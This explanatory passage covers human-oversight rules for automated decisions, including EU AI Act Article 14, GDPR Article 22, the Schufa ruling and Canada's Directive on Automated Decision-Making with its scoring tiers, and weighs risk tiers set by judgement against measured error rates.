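The EU AI Act treats many uses of AI in hiring, education, credit, public benefits and policing as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject an output and stop the system. These measures must be proportionate to the risk. The article doesn't generally require a person to check every output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exemptions from this rule for some police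 and border uses.

The EU planned to apply these duties from August 2026, but postponed them that year. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions made entirely by a computer, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents or another law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

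In those cases, the person affected starts the review, and no score is involved. This protects applicants who know about a refusal and have time to challenge it, but it does less for people who don't know their rights. It also does nothing about wrong decisions in the applicant's favour, such as a loan the borrower can't afford.

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's highest court made this harder in a 2023 case about Schufa, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even if a person is involved somewhere in the process.

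Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire before launching a system. It covers the decision, the people affected, and how serious and lasting the effects could be. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four levels, ranging from level I, where effects are small, brief and reversible, to level IV, where they are severe and permanent. Like the pharmacy's categories, the levels depend partly on whether a mistake can be undone.

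The questionnaire's score is based on answers about the system's design and possible effects, not on a count of its wrong decisions, so it isn't a measurement of category risk. A department can also lower the score by adding enough safeguards. Levels I and II cover scores up to 50 percent, and strong safeguards earn a deduction of 15 percent. With that deduction, a system that starts at 55 percent would drop from level III to level II, and a person would no longer have to make the final decision. That is reasonable if the safeguards work, but the deduction is given for having them, so the department would still need to measure whether they reduce errors.

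The European and Canadian rules all assign decisions to tiers by judgement, so they can apply before a system has made any decisions. Waiting for measured error rates would mean letting a new system reject benefit claims until it had harmed enough people for its mistakes to be measured. People assigning tiers by judgement can also consider things that are hard to measure, such as whether a person facing deportation deserves to have another person hear their case. The tier depends mainly on the type of decision, so a developer can't avoid the rule just by building a model that reports high confidence.

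The disadvantage is that a department can follow the directive exactly and still leave the larger source of harm without review. Suppose it runs two systems that each make 10,000 decisions a year. The first is at level III and gets 0.1 percent wrong, and each error does 20 units of harm. The second is at level II and gets 5 percent wrong, and each error does 1 unit. The first causes 200 units of harm a year and the second causes 500, but only the first must have a person make every final decision.

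Fixed tiers also give organisations a reason to argue about labels. Under the AI Act, a company can decide that a system with a use on the high-risk list isn't high-risk if the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't profile people. Software that sorts job applications by date would qualify. Summarising them for a recruiter is harder to classify, because a summary that leaves out an applicant's best qualification could determine the outcome. The company makes the initial judgement itself and has to document its reasoning.

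Measurement can still influence these rules. The European Commission can change the list of high-risk uses, and it must consider evidence that a use has already caused harm. An organisation can act sooner by treating the legal tier as a minimum. In the Canadian example, the department could review some level II decisions that the directive doesn't require it to review. It can't reduce the number of level III decisions that people make, but it can use measured error rates to decide which ones need an hour of a caseworker's time and which need only ten minutes.
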